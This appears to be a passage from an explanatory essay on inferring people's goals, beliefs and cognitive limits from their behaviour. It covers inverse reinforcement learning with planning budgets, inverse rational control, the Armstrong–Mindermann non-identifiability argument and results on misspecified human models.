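The large gain in the maze comes from five simulated agents that planned the way the model assumes, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The fit recovered these budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted softmax noise was about the same for all five agents. But the rival models were easy to beat, because they did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the maze's exits. If that is right, the method inferred each agent's planning depth more reliably than its goal. The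 agents also chose with some randomness, so even a perfect model would have mispredicted some moves.

The colour game data came from 46,994 rounds played by people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who means a bluish purple may call it "blue" if another colour on the screen is also purple, having worked out that "purple" would leave the listener guessing. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The fitted budgets were plausible, since the least successful pairs seemed to use words literally and the more successful ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. Speakers also seemed to reason this way only in the hardest rounds. Yet the budgets hardly improved the predictions. A model with no such reasoning got 83.3 per cent right, more than the model with budgets fitted by difficulty. Skill was measured by how often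 a pair won this same game, so the link between budget and skill may partly reflect clearer descriptions rather than deeper reasoning.

In chess the goal is known, because players want to win, so only the budget has to be inferred. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, and took the number of positions as the budget. They first trained a network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then fitted the budgets to about 75,000 moves with information about the players. They compared this model with one that kept the length of the search fixed and, instead of softmax noise, fitted how much the search relies on the moves people usually play. The budget model's accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher, or one extra correct prediction in every 180 to 300 moves.

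Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The link with the player's own rating is the hardest to interpret. Every group shares the same network, so if strong players see immediately that a move is bad, the fitted model can only account for their better moves with a longer search. The result for time limits is better evidence that the budget measures planning, because it matches the hospital example's prediction for a shallow planner given more time. But these were ordinary games without randomly assigned time limits, and different people may prefer different formats.

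*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that lets planning depth vary from moment to moment. It cites evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower and that people stop exploring a line of play when it begins with a large loss. The researchers fitted one shared reward and several planning depths to the behaviour of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In situations not used for fitting, the model predicted 64.7 per cent of actions at the crossing, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole task. On the highway the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent.

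These gains are much larger than those in chess, and they come from real people whose goals the method had to infer. The meaning of the depths is less certain. The model for each depth adds up the rewards over that many steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. If the estimate were perfect, the models for all depths would produce the same actions, so part of the difference between them comes from errors in the estimate. A depth of five is therefore weak evidence that someone looked five steps ahead. Kim and colleagues call their depth weights a proxy and report that measures based on them correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

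### A mistaken picture of the world

The hospital visitor might also turn right because they wrongly believe the door is open, even though they have forgotten nothing, move as intended and plan far enough ahead. Inverse rational control is a method for inferring such false beliefs. It assumes that a subject acts as well as possible given its beliefs about the world, and looks for the beliefs and rewards that best explain its actions.

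The method separates the parameters $\phi$, which the experimenter knows and which describe how the world works, from the parameters $\theta$, which describe how the subject thinks it works and the subject's rewards and costs. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, estimate $\theta$ by alternating between two steps. They use the current $\theta$ to infer what the subject probably believed at each moment, then adjust $\theta$ to make the subject's actions more probable given those beliefs. The subject's choices follow the softmax rule with a small amount of noise.

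Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, so it was there 75 per cent of the time if the animal left the box alone. The animal assumed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, which imply 67 per cent. Coloured lights gave it an unreliable clue, and it received a penalty for travelling and for opening a box. From 5,000 time steps, Wu and colleagues approximately recovered its assumptions and penalties, but the errors were systematic. The estimates made the animal too optimistic about food and the penalty for opening a box too large, and these two errors largely cancelled out. If food is worth 1 point, an animal that gives food a probability of 0.6 and loses 0.3 points for opening the box expects to gain 0.3 points, and so does one that gives food a probability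 of 0.7 and loses 0.4. A second simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the original.

*Learning vs. minding* gives a similar example for movement. Suppose an object drifts back to its resting place by itself, and a person pushes it to bring it back sooner. Let $a$ be the drift (negative if the object returns by itself), $b$ the effect of a push, $\varepsilon$ the fraction of the drift that the person has learned about, and $q/r$ how much they mind the object being out of place compared with the effort of pushing. The best push is proportional to the object's distance from its resting place, with the multiplier

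$$K = \frac{\varepsilon a + \sqrt{(\varepsilon a)^2 + b^2\, q/r}}{b}$$

With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, $K = 1$ both for someone who has learned everything ($\varepsilon = 1$) and has a $q/r$ of 3, and for someone who has learned half ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) and has a $q/r$ of 2. They move identically, so no amount of recording in this one situation could show which of them needs teaching and which just minds effort less.

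In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement. Their simulated subject steers through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, so the subject must track its own position from the motion of the ground. They trained one neural network to act for every possible $\theta$, then searched for the $\theta$ that best explained a subject's paths. With 500 paths, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) also reports a successful recovery, using simulated brain activity as well as simulated behaviour.

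*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied the method to monkeys steering with a joystick. According to the fitted model, the monkeys changed how much they relied on what they saw when the joystick behaved unexpectedly, and they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The model reproduced their behaviour, but that doesn't confirm what the monkeys believed or valued, because slightly wrong parameter values also imitated the simulated animal at the feeding boxes well.

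Chen, Noel and colleagues met the same problem in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, which compared 14 autistic people with 25 others on the firefly task. The difference between the groups on any single parameter was small compared with the uncertainty. The groups separated better when the researchers combined the parameters, mainly how far people thought the joystick turned them, how unreliable they thought that turning was, and how much they minded turning the joystick. With at least eight parameters and only 39 people, some separation would appear by chance, so the result needs testing on new participants.

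A limit is easier to tell from noise or a different goal if someone has measured it separately. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* analyses tasks in which people follow a moving target. Earlier analyses of such tasks counted unsteady hands as poor vision, so they made people's eyesight seem worse than conventional tests did. The new method also models the movement, and estimates people's perceptual limits, their unsteadiness, their costs and their beliefs about how the target moves. The conventional tests provide an independent check on the perceptual limits, but not on the costs or beliefs.

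### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

More data would resolve some of these confusions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that others would remain even if the observer knew everything a person would ever do. The published version dates from 2018. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, $\pi$. The policy lists what the person does in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the person's limits and biases.
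2. The observer knows $\pi$ completely, and has to work out $p$ and $R$.
3. For any reward at all, some planner produces $\pi$. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$ will do. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
4. The usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, which here means the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
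5. Some absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. Any pair that fits already determines the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair.
6. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to state the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine.

The observer therefore will not find the reasonable pair by preferring the simplest one. The hospital visitor's right turn illustrates the competing pairs.

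| What the visitor wants | How the visitor plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Well |
| To reach the clinic | Too little |
| Nothing | Does what this visitor does, whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what this visitor does | Takes whatever is best right now |
| To avoid doing what this visitor does | Takes whatever is worst right now |
| To stay away from the clinic | Tries to get the worst result, but plans too little |

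The first two rows are reasonable, and the next three are the absurd pairs from step 5. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the second row, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. An assistant that accepted this pair would try to keep the visitor out of the clinic.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove step 3 and, for any programming language in which the few extra lines really are short, step 5. Step 6 is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people and cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for reading preferences from behaviour. It could be false, and the shortest description of what people do may be a sensible list of wants plus a few limits on memory and planning. Simplicity would still be an unreliable guide, because the absurd pairs would be only a few lines longer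 and the reversed pair would be about as short. At best, simplicity would slightly favour the sensible description, and that advantage would depend on the programming language.

The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. If a person's behaviour rules out no reward, that reward could be the person's real one.

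### What each reply assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", since a few assumptions about rewards and planners might be enough to infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

Psychology can supply assumptions about the planner. A designer could assume that people forget at a rate measured in a memory test, or that they search as far as their budget allows and then take the best option found. Either assumption excludes the planner that aims for the worst result, because no psychologist believes that people work that way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a version from economics in which getting information carries a penalty, and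 people's choices reveal both that penalty and the rewards. However, the inferred goal then depends on the theory. If the theory leaves out a limit, that limit will tend to appear as a preference in the fitted model.

Researchers don't have to infer people's goal when the task sets it, as chess does and laboratory tasks can. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, researchers told people which of two objectives to pursue while balancing a virtual object. They checked that their method could identify the objective from the movements, then applied it to monkeys, which they couldn't instruct. This approach assumes that people adopt the goal they are given, but a chess player may be trying out an opening or playing quickly to finish sooner. It also assumes that a limit measured with a known goal will be the same when the goal is unknown, although people's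 learning rates and forgetting have been found to vary between tasks.

The assistant could also ask the user. In the hospital example, "Are you looking for the clinic or the café?" would settle the question faster than any model, and for everyday help asking first seems best. Asking assumes that people know what they want and will say so, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An answer is also behaviour, so in principle the same argument applies to it, and the assistant has to assume that people who say "the clinic" usually mean it. Few users would object to that assumption. Asking is less useful for learning about limits, because people can say where they are going but often can't say how quickly they forget or how far ahead they plan.

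Interventions such as a reminder or extra time give the most information about limits, as active tests do with drivers. But the assistant has to assume that the intervention changes only one thing and doesn't affect the goal. A reminder about the clinic may make the visitor feel watched and give up on the coffee, and the assistant would then mistake embarrassment for a recovered memory. The formal argument also still applies, because a complete policy already includes what the person would do after every reminder.

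### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

The assumptions a designer chooses will still be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of misspecification, and ask whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can. For tasks with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Their construction makes the person unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data, but only when the reward has a particular value, and real people are unlikely to behave like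 that.

They also proved a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence between person and model}$$

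The divergence measures how different two sets of action probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 and the unknown is a position between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which is a typical miss of about 0.2. If $c$ is 0.01, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because the squared error between two positions in this range can't exceed 1.

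The bound can also be weak for particular biases. Hong and colleagues give a formula that limits the divergence when the model is wrong about how much a person discounts the future. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the formula allows a divergence of up to 800. A better model still guarantees a smaller limit on the error, but a limit this large is useless. The experiments are more informative. In simulations of grid walkers and moon-landing pilots who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred reward.

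Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who took them for good pilots would probably infer that the landing pad was closer to the crash than it was. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten people's pooled flights and treated it as the true human. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they blended more of this program into the assumed model. But blending moves the model straight towards the truth, and a psychologist revising a theory can't be sure of doing that. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single reward when the model is right, so their results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

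Larger errors about a person's bias do more damage. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming softmax choice for people who had a different bias made the inferred rewards much worse. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong amount did much better than softmax. For short-sighted drivers, even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than softmax. This suggests that, for an assistant, finding out whether the hospital visitor forgot or planned too little matters more than measuring either limit precisely.

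### Users who are still working out what they want

Most of these methods assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed while the assistant observes them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning, such as a film viewer trying different genres. They prove that if the assistant knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best genre well enough by copying the viewer's latest choice, but no algorithm can reliably learn how much the viewer likes each genre. For example, if the viewer ends up watching only thrillers, those choices don't show whether comedies are a close second.

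If the viewer instead settles into softmax choice, the assistant can recover the values from how often the viewer picks each genre. A viewer who picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent prefers thrillers by 1 point if the noise parameter is 1, since $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. The noise is useful here because it reveals how strong the preference is. But the assistant has to know the noise parameter. If it is 2, which means the viewer chooses more carefully, the same choices imply a difference of only half a point. An assistant that wrongly assumes someone is a careful chooser will therefore underestimate how strong their preference is.

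An assistant can sometimes help without deciding which explanation is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, and works out which actions remain possible in a new situation given that uncertainty. The paper is about people predicting AI systems, but an assistant could reason about its user in the same way. At the hospital junction, saying "that corridor is locked, and the clinic is round to the left" would help a visitor who forgot, slipped, planned too little or thought the door was open. A visitor who wanted coffee wouldn't need the directions, but hearing them would take only a couple of seconds.
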